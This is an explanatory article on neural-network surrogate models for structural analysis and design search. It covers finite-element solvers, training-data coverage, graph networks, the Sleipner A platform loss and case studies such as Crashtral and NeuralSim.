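# Learned simulators in structural engineering: training on solver outputs, design search, and how far the results can be trusted

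## Finite-element analysis, design search and the learned simulator

A learned simulator, also called a surrogate model, is a neural network or other fitted function that predicts how a structure will respond to load. Engineers train it on the results of finite-element analyses, the standard computer calculations of structural behaviour. Once trained, it produces an answer in milliseconds or seconds, while a conventional program can take minutes or hours. Engineers mainly use it for design search, in which an automatic procedure compares or adjusts many designs to find a light or cheap one that meets the constraints. Researchers have built learned simulators for building frames, concrete bridges, car parts and metal alloys. A group at the software company Autodesk paired one with a second network that chooses the sizes of a steel frame's beams and columns.

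The network is usually trained only on the results of another computer program, so its predictions of how a real building will behave can be no more trustworthy than those results.

### What an engineer has to show

Before anyone builds a structure, an engineer must show that it is strong, stiff and stable enough. Under the *International Building Code* (2018), a model code that many American states and cities adopt, a building must carry its factored loads (roughly, the expected loads multiplied by a safety margin) without exceeding the strength of its materials. It must also be stiff enough to limit how far its parts bend, and the design analysis must account for general stability. Stability is separate from strength because a slender column can bow sideways and collapse under a load far smaller than the load that would crush it.

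European practice groups these demands by consequence. The design guide *Steel Buildings in Europe* puts rupture, loss of stability and loss of equilibrium under "ultimate limit states", which concern safety, and comfort, appearance and normal use under "serviceability limit states". The European Commission's *Major Concepts of the EN Eurocodes* also lists fire resistance and robustness. A robust structure should not suffer disproportionate damage from an explosion, an impact or a human error.

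The International Building Code sets a stiffness limit for floor beams: a beam may sag by up to 1/360 of its span under the weight of people and furniture, which is 25 mm for a 9-metre beam. Engineers measure sideways movement by the drift ratio, which is the sideways displacement of one storey relative to the storey below, divided by the storey height. In *Serviceability Considerations*, the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) gives non-binding guidance that drift limits under wind usually range from 1/600 to 1/400, or 5 to 7.5 mm for a storey 3 metres high.

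### How finite-element analysis computes the answer

To check any of these limits an engineer needs forces, stresses and displacements. The equations that govern them in a continuous piece of steel or concrete rarely have a solution that anyone can write down for a real shape. Finite-element analysis gets round this by dividing the structure into small elements that meet at points called nodes, assuming a simple pattern of deformation inside each element, and solving the equations of equilibrium for all of them together. The program that does this is the solver. In the simplest case it solves

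Ku = f

Here f lists the loads applied at the nodes, u lists the unknown displacements of the nodes, and K is the stiffness matrix, a square table of numbers. Each entry of K gives the force at one node when that node or another moves by one unit and everything else stays fixed.

A two-storey frame is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose that the floors are rigid and move only sideways, and that each storey acts as a spring. Pushing the lower storey sideways by 1 mm takes 20 kilonewtons (kN), and the upper storey takes 10 kN. Wind pushes on the first floor with 20 kN and on the roof with 60 kN. If u₁ and u₂ are the displacements of the first floor and the roof in millimetres, equilibrium requires

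30u₁ − 10u₂ = 20

−10u₁ + 10u₂ = 60

The four coefficients on the left are the entries of K. The 30 is the sum of 20 and 10, because moving the first floor deforms both storeys. The solution is u₁ = 4 mm and u₂ = 10 mm. The upper storey therefore deforms by 6 mm, and if it is 3 metres high, its drift ratio is 6/3000, or 1/500. This meets the loosest of the usual wind limits but not the strictest.

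The solver first finds displacements, then calculates internal forces from the differences between them. The upper storey carries 10 × (10 − 4) = 60 kN, which matches the load on the roof, as it should. The forces are as accurate as the displacements in this toy frame, but they are often less accurate in a large model made of solid or plate elements.

Ku = f also assumes that doubling the loads doubles the displacements. Once steel yields or concrete cracks, K changes as the structure deforms, and the solver has to apply the load in steps and solve again at each one. A single linear solution does not show buckling, which needs a further calculation.

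### Why design search is slow

Each solver run checks one design. A frame whose beams and columns fall into 20 groups, with 10 steel sections to choose from for each group, has 10²⁰ possible designs, too many to check them all. An engineer cannot size the groups one at a time either, because in most frames a stiffer member carries more load and so changes the forces in its neighbours. Search algorithms check only a tiny fraction of the possible designs, but that can still be thousands, each with its own stiffness matrix K.

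Design search takes especially long when each solver run is slow. *Deep learning driven framework for optimization of polycrystalline microstructures* (2026) describes searches for arrangements of metal grains that meet competing strength requirements. The 17 searches would have taken about 85,000 hours with the solver, close to ten years of continuous computing. The researchers instead ran the solver 600 times, which took about 300 hours, and spent another 8 hours training a network on the results. The searches then used the network in place of the solver.

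Estimating a probability of failure also multiplies the solver runs, because the engineer has to vary loads and material strengths around each design. *A surrogate-based approach to accelerate the design and build phases* (2025) reports that a reinforced-concrete bridge problem needed over 1,000 solver runs without a surrogate and 24 with one, with an error of 0.68%. The surrogate was Kriging, a statistical method of interpolation, and the procedure placed new runs where the boundary between safe and failed designs was most uncertain. So a surrogate doesn't have to be a neural network, and the number of solver runs it needs depends heavily on where those runs are placed.

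### The learned simulator and its training range

A design x consists of a structure's geometry, member sizes, materials and loads, and s(x) is the solver's result for that design. A learned simulator is a function g with many adjustable numbers. Engineers run the solver on a set of designs, then fit g to the resulting pairs of x and s(x) so that g(x) comes close to s(x). This fitting is called training, and the pairs used for it are the training data. The engineers hold back other pairs, called the test data, and use them only to measure g's error afterwards.

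The network is faster because one evaluation replaces a whole cycle of assembling the stiffness matrix K and solving for the displacements u, according to *Discrete energy as an exact label-free training objective for finite-element surrogates* (2026). However, the solver normally has to be run beforehand to generate the training data.

A small error in g(x) can matter a lot, depending on which quantity the code limits. Suppose a network predicts displacements of 4 mm and 9 mm for the two-storey frame above. The roof displacement is 10% too small. But drift is the difference between two displacements, so the upper storey's predicted drift is 5 mm instead of 6 mm, an error of 17%. The predicted drift ratio is then 1/600, so a frame that fails the strictest wind limit appears to pass it.

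The fit also holds only within the training range, which is the set of geometries, loads, materials and sizes covered by the solver runs used to train the network. For example, Chang, Lin and Cheng (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks for Structural Displacement Prediction*, ran the commercial solver ANSYS 500 times on one two-storey steel frame, 6 metres high and 4 metres wide. They varied only the horizontal forces at the two floor levels, between 50 and 230 kN.

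Their network takes the stiffness of every beam and column as an input, so it will return a displacement for a frame with thicker columns. But the columns do not vary across the 500 runs, so the network could not learn from them how column size affects displacement, and test cases from the same runs could not reveal the gap. This may not matter much for monitoring one existing frame under varying loads, which is the use Chang and colleagues have in mind. A search over column sizes, however, would be outside the training range from the first step.

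### Four links from the structure to the network

Between a real structure and a learned simulator's prediction stand two other things, a mathematical model and a solver. The mathematical model is a set of equations together with assumptions about supports, materials and loads. The solver replaces those equations with a finite number of elements and solves them approximately, and the network approximates the solver. Each step adds an error of its own, and for any predicted quantity the errors add up:

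reality − network = (reality − mathematical model) + (mathematical model − solver) + (solver − network)

A test against held-out solver results measures only the last bracketed term. The other two terms may cancel each other or add up without changing the test score.

Engineers have separate names for the checks on the first two brackets. *What is Verification and Validation?*, a leaflet from NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, defines verification as the work of establishing that the computer model is faithful to the equations behind it and solves them accurately. Validation is the work of finding out how closely a model matches the real world, given what it is to be used for. More loosely, verification checks that a model computes what it is meant to compute, and validation compares its results with physical behaviour. (Machine-learning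 researchers also speak of a "validation set", by which they mean held-back data for tuning a network. That has nothing to do with validation in the engineer's sense.)

Much of verification concerns the mesh, the pattern of elements. The usual check is to repeat the analysis with smaller elements and see whether the answer changes. The user has to do this, because a software company cannot know whether each customer's mesh is fine enough. NAFEMS says the lack of such studies is often the largest omission in the verification of solid-mechanics models. Validation needs physical experiments. Even a simple one can show how far an assumption is from reality. For example, no laboratory can build the perfectly clamped beam end that is easy to write into the equations.

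Better training does not fix any of this. *Discrete energy as an exact label-free training objective for finite-element surrogates* trains a network without solver results, by directly minimising the energy of the finite-element model. The paper states that "exact" in its title refers to the training objective on the chosen mesh. A network that reached the minimum would reproduce that mesh's answer, including any errors in it.

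### The loss of Sleipner A

On 23 August 1991, the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform sank in a fjord near Stavanger, Norway, while its builder was lowering it in the water to prepare for fitting the deck. The accident is the standard example of a conventional finite-element analysis that gave a badly wrong result nobody caught.

The base was 110 metres high and consisted of 24 hollow cells. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) explains that the small triangular shafts between the cells, called tricells, were open at the top and filled with seawater, so their walls had to resist the water pressure. One wall failed under about 65 metres of water. The pumps could not keep up, and the structure sank about 18 minutes later. All 22 people on board escaped unhurt, according to Lindberg's *Sleipner A GBS*, a history from the Norwegian Petroleum Museum.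 Collins and colleagues put the total loss at about $700 million.

Statoil, the state oil company that had ordered the platform, published its findings that October. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) reports that the solver's model had 23,000 elements and, in the region that failed, gave shear forces only 53% of the correct values. (Shear is the force that tends to slide one slice of a wall past the next.) Later accounts put the shortfall at between 43% and 47%. Statoil also found that the reinforcement was badly detailed and that a joint needing its own analysis never got one, so correct forces alone would not have produced a safe design.

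The missing shear force takes one line to calculate. A wall of span L under uniform pressure p passes half the load to each end, so the shear there is pL/2 per unit of height. *The Sleipner Incident* (NAFEMS, 2016) revisits the case using a simplified tricell with a 5-metre wall and a pressure of 1, which gives a shear of 2.5. The finite-element model gave exactly 2.5 on every mesh when the analyst added up the forces at the nodes. Reading the shear from the stresses inside coarse, skewed elements like those of the original design gave an error of about 48%. Ordinary elements keep the forces at the nodes in balance with the load, but the stresses inside them balance only approximately, and the approximation is poor when the elements are large or distorted.

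Wackers (2004) recounts in *Resonating Cultures* that the mesh became coarser when the designers filled in the sharp corners to shorten the tricell walls, which cut the number of elements across each wall from six to four. The remaining elements were skewed by 13 and 26 degrees, within the 45 degrees the team's handbook accepted. Two consultants reviewed the skewed elements and left those in the tricells unchanged. Wackers concludes that there was "no error" by the working standards of the time. He explains persuasively why each choice looked reasonable, but the hand calculation was available then and would have shown that the number was wrong.

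The mathematical model was also wrong. The designers calculated how much shear the wall could bear using a formula from the 1977 Norwegian concrete code, which Collins and colleagues found to overstate the benefit of compression in the wall. Under the code, the wall should have held until the water stood 120 metres above it, almost twice the depth at which it broke. Collins and colleagues used a more realistic model of cracked concrete and predicted failure at 62 metres. A full-scale trial of eight test sections confirmed the cause, according to *The Sleipner Sinking and Draugen* (2018).

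Suppose engineers had trained a learned simulator on runs of the original Sleipner model, and it matched held-back runs to within 1%. It would still have predicted only a little over half the true shear. Training it on more runs with the same kind of mesh would only have brought its predictions closer to the same wrong value.

Automatic screening made the real mistake harder to see. The design software checked several thousand locations under several hundred load cases and selected the critical ones for engineers to examine by hand. It never selected the ends of the tricell walls, because the computed shear there was too low and the computed strength too high. For the replacement, the engineers went back to the slide-rule methods used for the first platforms of this type. They had designed the whole structure, and most of it was standing, by the time the new computer results were ready.

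## How a network is trained on solver runs

Before training a learned simulator, engineers choose what to vary, which designs to run through the solver and which results to discard. These choices determine much of the simulator's accuracy. The steps are much the same for a small beam and a whole car.

### Choosing parameters and ranges

Singh (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Graph Neural Networks and Physics-Informed Learning*, compared several kinds of network on a short steel I-beam, clamped at one end and loaded at the other. Singh varied six dimensions of the beam, two material constants, and the size, type and distribution of the load. The web (the upright plate in the middle) was 8 to 12 mm thick, and the beam was 280 to 320 mm long, so a 400 mm beam is outside the training range.

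Each extra parameter requires more solver runs, so engineers often vary several together. In *CarCrashNet*, Elrefaie, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe a public collection of crash simulations. For whole vehicles, they varied the impact speed between 50 and 64 km/h and used two scale factors to make the front supports and lower rails up to 10% thicker or thinner. In the Chevrolet Silverado pickup, those two factors control 78 groups of parts. All the groups under one factor change together, so the runs provide no evidence about which groups matter. A design search that thickened one rail and thinned another would go outside the range of the training data, even if each thickness stayed within its 10% limits.

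### Choosing which designs to run

The simplest way to choose parameter values for the solver runs is at random, but this can leave gaps. With ten random runs, the chance that none falls in a given tenth of a parameter's range is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Latin hypercube sampling prevents such gaps by dividing each parameter's range into as many equal slices as there are runs and placing exactly one run in each slice.

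Singh used this method, but it covers the parameters one at a time, and combinations are much harder to cover. The I-beam has nine continuous parameters. Splitting each range into just two halves gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Singh's larger data set has 1,500 runs shared among three types of load, so each combination gets about one run per load type.

Latin hypercube sampling also rarely lands on the corners, where every parameter is at a limit. Elrefaie and colleagues therefore ran the baseline vehicle, the extremes of each parameter and the corners before filling in the interior. For one car, the Dodge Neon, they chose later runs from a pool of candidates, each time picking the design farthest from its nearest existing run.

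That rule depends only on the inputs. An adaptive plan also uses the solver's results. The bridge study, for example, placed new runs near the boundary between safe and failed designs. Some engineers also add runs during the design search.

### Running the solver and discarding failures

Singh used the same mesh for every beam and changed only the positions of its nodes. This makes networks easier to compare, but every training example has the same number of nodes, joined in the same way. The data therefore cannot be used to test how the network would do on a finer mesh.

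Some runs stop early because an element has turned inside out or the solution does not converge, and others finish with nonsensical results. A crash simulation is suspect if hourglass energy is a large share of the total energy. Hourglass energy is the energy that goes into false zigzag deformations that simplified elements cannot resist. Elrefaie and colleagues keep the hourglass energy of each run with its results.

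Deleting bad runs is necessary, but failures are seldom spread evenly. They tend to cluster close to collapse, where members are thin and loads are high. Suppose 50 of 1,000 frame analyses fail, all of them with the slenderest columns. Without those runs, the network has no examples of such frames, yet it will still return smooth, plausible predictions for them. The test data cannot expose the problem, because they lack the same frames. With a record of which designs failed, later users would at least know where not to search.

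Runs that succeed still need to be checked against independent results, such as those from another solver or physical tests. Elrefaie and colleagues compared the open-source solver they used, OpenRadioss, with the commercial solver LS-DYNA on a detailed vehicle model. The peak force on the wall differed by 7.2% and the peak internal energy by 0.5%. Compared with published physical tests, the peak wall force from OpenRadioss was about 14.6% too high and the crash pulse about 19.6% too short.

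### Splitting the data

Singh used 80% of the runs for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for the final test. A random split like this gives a fair test only if the runs are independent. If the data contain near-copies of one design, most go into the training set and a few into the test set, and the network can score well by memorizing training examples.

Suppose a one-storey frame comes in five column sizes, which give it a sideways stiffness of 10, 14, 20, 28 or 40 kN per millimetre. An engineer runs the solver on each version under 100 different loads and puts a random fifth of the 500 runs in the test set. Instead of a network, the engineer could use a crude rule that finds a training run with the same column size and scales its displacement in proportion to the load. Each size has about 80 training runs, so the rule's test error is zero, even though the rule contains no information about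 how column size affects stiffness.

If the engineer instead holds back every run of the third size, the rule has no record for that size. Suppose it uses the next size down. At a load of 70 kN it then predicts 70/14 = 5 mm, when the true displacement is 70/20 = 3.5 mm, and the error is 43% at every load. A design search uses the network on frames that nobody has analysed, and only this second split tests how well it will do on them.

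The remedy is to split the data by design, keeping all the runs of one frame on the same side of the split. Snapshots from a single crash should also stay together, since two moments a few milliseconds apart are almost identical. Chang and colleagues could not have split their 500 runs by frame, because all of them used the same frame. Elrefaie and colleagues chose their test cases at the start and kept the same ones as the training set grew, so that scores from different stages remain comparable.

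### Fitting and scoring

Training starts with random numbers in the network and repeats the same cycle many times. In each cycle, the program predicts the results for a batch of training designs and calculates the loss, a measure of error that is usually the average squared difference between the predictions and the solver's results. It then adjusts every number slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Before training, engineers rescale the inputs so that a large quantity such as steel's stiffness does not outweigh a small one such as a thickness. They take the scaling limits from the training runs alone, so that no information from the test set enters training.

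Singh's main score is a field error, which is the square root of the summed squared errors at all nodes, divided by the same quantity for the true displacements. Many papers instead report R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average. R² can make a model look more accurate than it is. For example, Singh's simplest graph network had an R² of 0.99 but a field error of 9.7%.

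### Regression on a few parameters

The oldest kind of surrogate takes a short list of design parameters and returns one or a few numbers. Elrefaie and colleagues' bumper-beam data suit this approach well. The dataset contains 14,742 runs, each with seven parameters (including impact speed, thickness and pole diameter) and outputs such as peak force. Engineers can fit the data with a plain neural network, decision trees or a polynomial.

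Gaussian process regression, also known as Kriging, predicts a new design's result as a weighted sum of known results, with weights that depend on how similar the designs are. A common choice sets the correlation between two designs at exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between them in parameter space and ℓ is a length fitted to the data. The method also estimates its own uncertainty, and Lucchetti, Cadini and colleagues (2025) observe in *Graph Network-based Structural Simulator* that it works well with few runs. Far from every known run, the weights shrink and the prediction usually returns towards an average value. The standard calculation also slows as data accumulate, because doubling the number of runs multiplies the work by eight.

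Crash injuries are hard for this kind of surrogate to predict. *Surrogate-Assisted Pedestrian Protection Design via a Foundation Model-Orchestrated Workflow* (2026) predicts injuries to a pedestrian's leg from a car's design parameters, with an average R² of 0.87. That leaves 13% of the variance unexplained, so a typical error is about √0.13, or 36%, of the standard deviation across designs. Such predictions may be accurate enough to discard poor designs, but they are hardly accurate enough to rank good ones.

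Regression has a more basic limit in building design because its list of parameters is fixed. A surrogate for a three-bay frame has no inputs to describe a fourth bay.

### Graph networks and message passing

A graph network avoids the fixed list. For a building frame, each joint becomes a node and each beam or column becomes an edge between two nodes. Node i starts with a state vᵢ, a list of numbers that encodes its position, support and load. The edge between nodes i and j has a list eᵢⱼ, which can hold the member's length and stiffness. In message passing, every node then updates its state from its neighbours' states. Lucchetti and colleagues write the update in three parts:

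mᵢⱼ = φ(vᵢ, vⱼ, eᵢⱼ)

mᵢ = the sum of mᵢⱼ over all neighbours j

vᵢ′ = γ(vᵢ, mᵢ)

The first line computes a message along each member from the states at its two ends. The second adds up the messages arriving at a joint (they can also be combined in other ways), and the third computes the joint's new state. After several rounds, a final small network turns each state into a displacement or a force. The functions φ and γ are also small neural networks, and the same pair can be used for every joint and member, so a graph network accepts a frame of any size, though its predictions may be poor for sizes outside the training range.

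An old method for solving Ku = f has the same form. The equilibrium equations of the two-storey frame in the previous section can be rearranged to give each floor's displacement from its neighbour's:

u₁ = (20 + 10u₂)/30

u₂ = (60 + 10u₁)/10

The calculation starts with both displacements at zero and applies the two formulas repeatedly, each time using the values from the previous round. The first round gives 0.67 and 6 mm, the second 2.67 and 6.67 mm, and the fourth 3.56 and 8.89 mm, approaching the exact answer of 4 and 10 mm. In the first round, u₁ reflects only the 20 kN on its own floor, and the roof's 60 kN affects it from the second round on. A trained network can need fewer rounds because its functions are fitted to the answer and its starting states already contain the loads.

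### How far the effect of a load can travel

Each round carries information across one member, so after M rounds a joint's state can depend only on joints up to M members away. In a real structure, however, a push on the roof changes the force in the ground-floor columns no matter how tall the building is.

In a ten-storey building with 10 kN of wind load on each floor, the ground storey must carry all 100 kN. If its stiffness is 20 kN per millimetre, it deforms by 5 mm, which is a drift ratio of 1/600 for a storey 3 metres high. A graph network with three rounds of message passing gives the first-floor joints load information only from floors one to four, which account for 40 kN. If another 50 kN is applied at the roof, the true drift ratio of the ground storey rises to 1/400, but the network's prediction for it does not change. Training cannot fix this. Training data in which every floor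 always has the same wind load would hide the fault, because the network could infer the total from the lower floors.

More rounds take more computation. If each round mixes a joint's state with its neighbours' states, many rounds can also make all the states nearly alike, an effect called over-smoothing. One response is to base the number of rounds on the number of storeys, as StructGNN, a graph network for building frames, does. *Prediction of the Most Fire-Sensitive Point in Building Structures* (2025) adopts a similar rule from earlier work for buildings with two to seven storeys.

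Setting the number of rounds by the number of storeys makes sense for loads that travel down a tall frame, but is less convincing for a low, wide one. A single-storey frame with ten bays would get one round, yet a push at one end loads columns at the other. If the engineer adds nodes along the members, the storey count also stops measuring how far information has to travel. Chang and colleagues refine their frame by repeatedly cutting every member in half, and each cut doubles the number of rounds needed for information to pass from one joint to the next.

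Designers have several other ways round the limit:

- *Deep Learning-Based Metamodeling of Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2026) adds each round's result to the old state instead of replacing it. This reduces over-smoothing and so makes more rounds practical.
- *Learning to simulate and design for structural engineering* (2020), which presents the Autodesk frame simulator NeuralSim, tests messages that also carry information about a member's place in the whole building.
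- Lucchetti and colleagues connect every pair of points within a chosen radius. They studied a high-frequency pulse running along a beam, and set the radius to suit the wavelength.
- Cai and Jelovica (2025), in *Heterogeneous Graph Representation of Stiffened Panels with Non-Uniform Boundary Conditions and Loads*, make the graph coarser. They treat each stiffener, and each plate between stiffeners, as one unit with separate nodes for its geometry, edges and loads. A whole panel is then only a few steps across.

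The simplest way to provide the load to the network is to include it in every node's initial input. This works when a few numbers fully describe the loading, but not for a building with a different load on every floor.

### Meshes, grids and patches

A mesh-based network treats each node of the solver's mesh as a graph node and uses message passing to predict its displacement. For a crash or a vibration, it often predicts one small time step at a time and uses each prediction as the next input, so errors can build up.

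Small movements also cause numerical problems. If a point one metre along a beam moves by a micrometre, its position changes from 1.000000 to 1.000001 metres. Single-precision arithmetic carries about seven digits, so a velocity calculated from those two positions has roughly one reliable digit. Lucchetti and colleagues avoid this by measuring each point's displacement from its starting position.

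A transformer removes the limit on reach. It splits its input into units called tokens and computes a weight for every pair of tokens, a step called attention. Each token's new state is a weighted sum over all the others, so one step connects the whole structure. This takes a lot of computation for large meshes, because a car mesh with a million elements has about 10¹² pairs. Grouping neighbouring elements into 10,000 patches, with one token per patch, cuts that to about 10⁸.

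Attention seems better suited to gathering information from a whole structure, and message passing to interactions between nearby parts. *Automotive Crash Dynamics Modeling Accelerated with Machine Learning* (2025) found this difference when it tried a transformer, which uses attention, and a mesh graph network, which uses message passing, on crash simulations. It judged both workable. According to *BAT-NO* (2026), a paper on predicting the crash behaviour of vehicle components, at least one newer crash model combines attention and message passing.

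### The I-beam comparison

Singh trained graph networks on the mesh, and also a U-Net, a type of network designed for images, on a regular grid of small cells. These are the field errors on held-out runs:

| Network | Bending both ways and torsion, 50–100 kN | Bending about the strong axis, 200–250 kN |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network, plain averaging | 9.7% | 8.8% |
| Graph network, weighted averaging | 6.9% | 5.5% |
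| Learned message passing | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| Learned message passing with physics loss | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| Graph transformer | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| U-Net, best result | 25.5% | 13.1% |

Singh attributes the graph networks' better results to the mesh, which keeps the exact shape of the beam, while the grid blurs its thin plates. This explanation is plausible, although a finer grid did no better than a coarse one on the mixed loads. Among the graph networks, replacing plain averages with learned messages more than halved the error.

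The comparison shows little about how well message passing carries information about a load through a structure, because Singh gave every node its own coordinates and all the beam's parameters, including the size and type of the load. A network could do well on that information with hardly any message passing, and Singh did not test a network without message passing. The graph transformer also has limited reach, because it applies attention only to each node's neighbours.

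The percentages are also safer to use than the errors in millimetres. For bending about the strong axis, learned message passing had a field error of 4.0% on both the low and the high loads. The high loads are about three times larger, so in a linear problem the displacements and their absolute errors should be too. The reported absolute errors differ by a factor of more than 40, which suggests a mistake in units or scaling.

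### Adding the equations to the loss

Physics-informed training adds a second term to the loss, which penalises predictions that break the governing equations. Singh used the Navier-Cauchy equation for a linear elastic solid:

μ∇²u + (μ + λ)∇(∇·u) + F = 0

Here u is the displacement at each point, μ and λ are stiffness constants of the material, and F is any force spread through the inside of the beam, which Singh set to zero. For a predicted displacement the left-hand side is generally not zero. What remains is the residual, the force imbalance at that point. The total loss is

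loss = data loss + α × physics loss

where the physics loss is the average squared residual over randomly chosen points, and α sets its weight.

Training with a fixed α from the start failed. The error on the tuning data fluctuated or rose while the training error fell. Singh avoided this by first training on solver results alone, then gradually raising α from zero. The extra stage cut the field error from 4.04% to 3.58% for high loads and from 3.83% to 3.68% for mixed loads.

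The improvement may not come from the equation. As Singh acknowledges, the second network also trained for longer and used a different activation function, the function that each unit of a network applies to its input. The first network used ReLU, which consists of two straight lines. A network built from straight pieces has second derivatives of zero almost everywhere, and every term in the equation except F is a second derivative. The residual would therefore vanish whatever the network predicted, so Singh needed a smooth function for the physics loss to have any effect. A fair test would have given the network without the physics loss the same smooth function and the same extra training.

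A prediction can have zero residual and still be wrong. An undeformed beam satisfies the equation, and so does twice the correct displacement. Singh's physics loss has no term for the beam's end face, where the load acts, or for the clamped end. It can penalise a displacement with the wrong shape but not one with the right shape and the wrong size, so the network has to learn the size from the solver runs. Training on the energy of the finite-element model, described in the previous section, avoids this problem because the energy includes the work done by the loads.

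The physics loss can also use the wrong equation. The Navier-Cauchy equation describes steel that springs back when the load is removed, so if the real beam would yield, the loss trains the network towards the wrong answer.

### Mistral Crash Dynamics

In December 2026 Mistral, a French AI company, announced Mistral Crash Dynamics, or Crashtral, a transformer that predicts how a whole vehicle deforms in a frontal crash. Its largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, compared with about 300,000 in Singh's message-passing network.

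*Mistral AI Releases Crashtral, a 1.5B Crash Simulation Foundation Model* (Razzaq, 2026) describes a network trained on crashes simulated in OpenRadioss. The researchers ran 55,049 crashes of ten publicly available vehicle models, which took about 12 million processor-core hours, or roughly 220 per crash. They trained the main model on 39,824 of those runs, covering eight vehicles. The network divides each part of a vehicle into patches of at most 128 elements, and adds tokens for whole parts and for connections such as welds and bolts. It first predicts the motion of each part, then corrects it patch by patch and node by node. The user can request any moment of the crash directly, so errors do not build up from step to step.

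On one pickup truck, versions of the network trained for that vehicle had an average displacement error of 7.80 mm at the smallest size and 7.11 mm at the largest, a 9% reduction for a network about 50 times bigger. The best competing design had an error of 8.48 mm. A single network trained on all eight vehicles also beat eight networks trained on one vehicle each, according to Faisal (2026), in *Mistral Unveils Crashtral, a Physics AI That Simulates Car Crashes in Seconds*.

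Errors were far larger on a vehicle the network had not trained on. Razzaq reports an error of 106.2 mm on an unseen pickup, which fell to 16.9 mm after further training on 100 simulations of that pickup. Training on eight vehicles did reduce the number of simulations needed to adapt to a new one. Faisal reports that the model needed 44 for an unfamiliar truck, while a model trained on a single vehicle needed 108. Mistral says that adapting to a mesh finer than any in the main training data took one-eighteenth as much data as training from scratch, and Faisal puts the resulting error at about 3%.

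So a carmaker with a new model would still have to run the solver dozens of times before using the network on it. Dotson (2026), in *Mistral introduces Crashtral to bring physics AI simulations to automotive engineering*, reports that Mistral expects engineers to use Crashtral to narrow down the designs that go on to full simulation and physical tests.

The training range is also narrow, despite the number of runs. The network takes impact speed as an input, but in every simulation the vehicle hits a rigid wall head-on at 56.3 km/h.

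## Sizing a steel frame with two networks

A learned simulator only scores designs, so something else has to propose them. In 2020 Kai-Hung Chang and Chin-Yi Cheng of Autodesk Research trained a second network to do this for steel building frames. *Learning to simulate and design for structural engineering* describes both the simulator, NeuralSim, and the design network, NeuralSizer. Later networks predict far more than NeuralSim did, but the paper sets out the method for buildings in enough detail to show what the method optimises and leaves out.

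The engineer first fixes the skeleton, which is the position of every column and beam. The networks then choose only the steel sections, using one of five square tubes for each column and one of nine I-shaped sections for each beam. One four-storey building in the paper has 188 beams and 124 columns, which gives 9¹⁸⁸ × 5¹²⁴, or about 10²⁶⁶, possible designs.

The aim is the lightest frame that meets two constraints. Every storey's drift ratio must stay below a limit under earthquake loads, and the frame may use at most six different sections, because variety adds to manufacturing and transport costs. Chang and Cheng tried drift limits of 0.015 and 0.025, or 1/67 and 1/40. These are much looser than the usual wind limits of 1/600 to 1/400, because building codes allow more damage in a rare, strong earthquake than in a gale.

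### Four thousand synthetic buildings

Chang and Cheng had no collection of real designs to train on, so they wrote a program to generate buildings. It drew a rectangular site with sides of 18 to 122 metres, divided it into bays 8.5 to 12.2 metres wide, picked a connected group of bays at random and repeated that floor plan for up to ten storeys, each 4.9 metres high. The program then gave each beam and column a random section. The spans, materials, sections and loads were those of a structural design company.

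They ran 4,000 of these buildings through Autodesk Robot Structural Analysis, a commercial solver, and kept the drift ratios under earthquake loads in two horizontal directions. They used 3,200 buildings for training, 400 for tuning and 400 for the final test. No building is in more than one set, but the test buildings came from the same program as the training buildings, and none has a setback, a taller ground floor or a structural wall.

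Choosing sections at random also narrows the data, because strong and weak columns almost always average out in a storey with 31 columns. If the five sections are numbered 1 to 5, the storey average is 3, with a standard deviation of only about 0.25. A storey built entirely of the strongest section is nearly eight standard deviations from that average. Yet a sensible design puts strong columns at the bottom and weak ones at the top. NeuralSim's training data contain uniformly strong or weak storeys only in very small buildings, where a few random choices can coincide.

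### How NeuralSim predicts drift

NeuralSim reverses the usual graph of a frame by making each beam or column a node and using edges to connect members that meet. An extra node represents the ground. Each member's node starts with 19 numbers for the positions of its two ends, its type and section, and information about its load, such as the floor area it supports. The network expands these to 512 numbers and runs five rounds of message passing, in which each member averages the messages from its neighbours.

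The network then averages the states of all the members in storey k to get a single list of numbers, oₖ. A decoder updates these lists one at a time from the roof to the ground:

oₖ ← ψ(oₖ, oₖ₊₁)

Here ψ is a small neural network and oₖ₊₁ is the updated list for the storey above. The decoder carries information from the roof of a ten-storey building to its ground floor, which five rounds of message passing could not do. It does not carry information upwards, although the earthquake force on an upper floor depends on the mass and stiffness of the whole building.

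Two final networks take each storey's list as input. One predicts the drift ratios and the other predicts whether they exceed 0.015. Removing the pass/fail task more than doubled the average drift error, and removing the roof-to-ground decoder raised it by 35%.

On the test buildings, NeuralSim had a relative accuracy of 97.36%, or an average error of about 2.6%. It took 6.8 milliseconds per building, compared with 13 seconds for Robot. A variant with extra information about each member's place in the building reached 98.22% but took 44 milliseconds, so Chang and Cheng used the faster version to train NeuralSizer.

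The pass/fail output was right for 95.64% of storeys, or wrong for about one in 23. A building fails if any storey fails. If the errors were independent, all ten predictions would be right for 64% of ten-storey buildings (0.9564¹⁰). Errors probably cluster in the same buildings, which would make the true share higher, but the paper gives no figure for whole buildings.

### Gradients through a frozen simulator

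NeuralSizer takes the skeleton with no sections assigned. After five rounds of message passing, it combines each member's state with a summary of the whole building and outputs that member's probability for each section. The training program picks a section for every member and passes the completed frame to NeuralSim, which predicts the drift. A loss L combines the frame's mass with penalties for breaking the constraints.

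To reduce L, the program has to know how it changes with NeuralSizer's adjustable numbers θ. If y stands for the chosen sections and d for the predicted drift ratios, the drift part of the answer is

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂d × ∂d/∂y × ∂y/∂θ

The middle factor is difficult to compute because Robot calculates a frame's drift but not its derivative with respect to each section. Estimating the derivatives by changing one member at a time would take 312 extra runs for the four-storey building, or more than an hour at 13 seconds each. NeuralSim consists entirely of differentiable functions, so one backward pass gives all the derivatives.

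Chang and Cheng kept NeuralSim's weights frozen during this training. Otherwise the program could have reduced the loss by making NeuralSim predict smaller drifts, without improving the frames.

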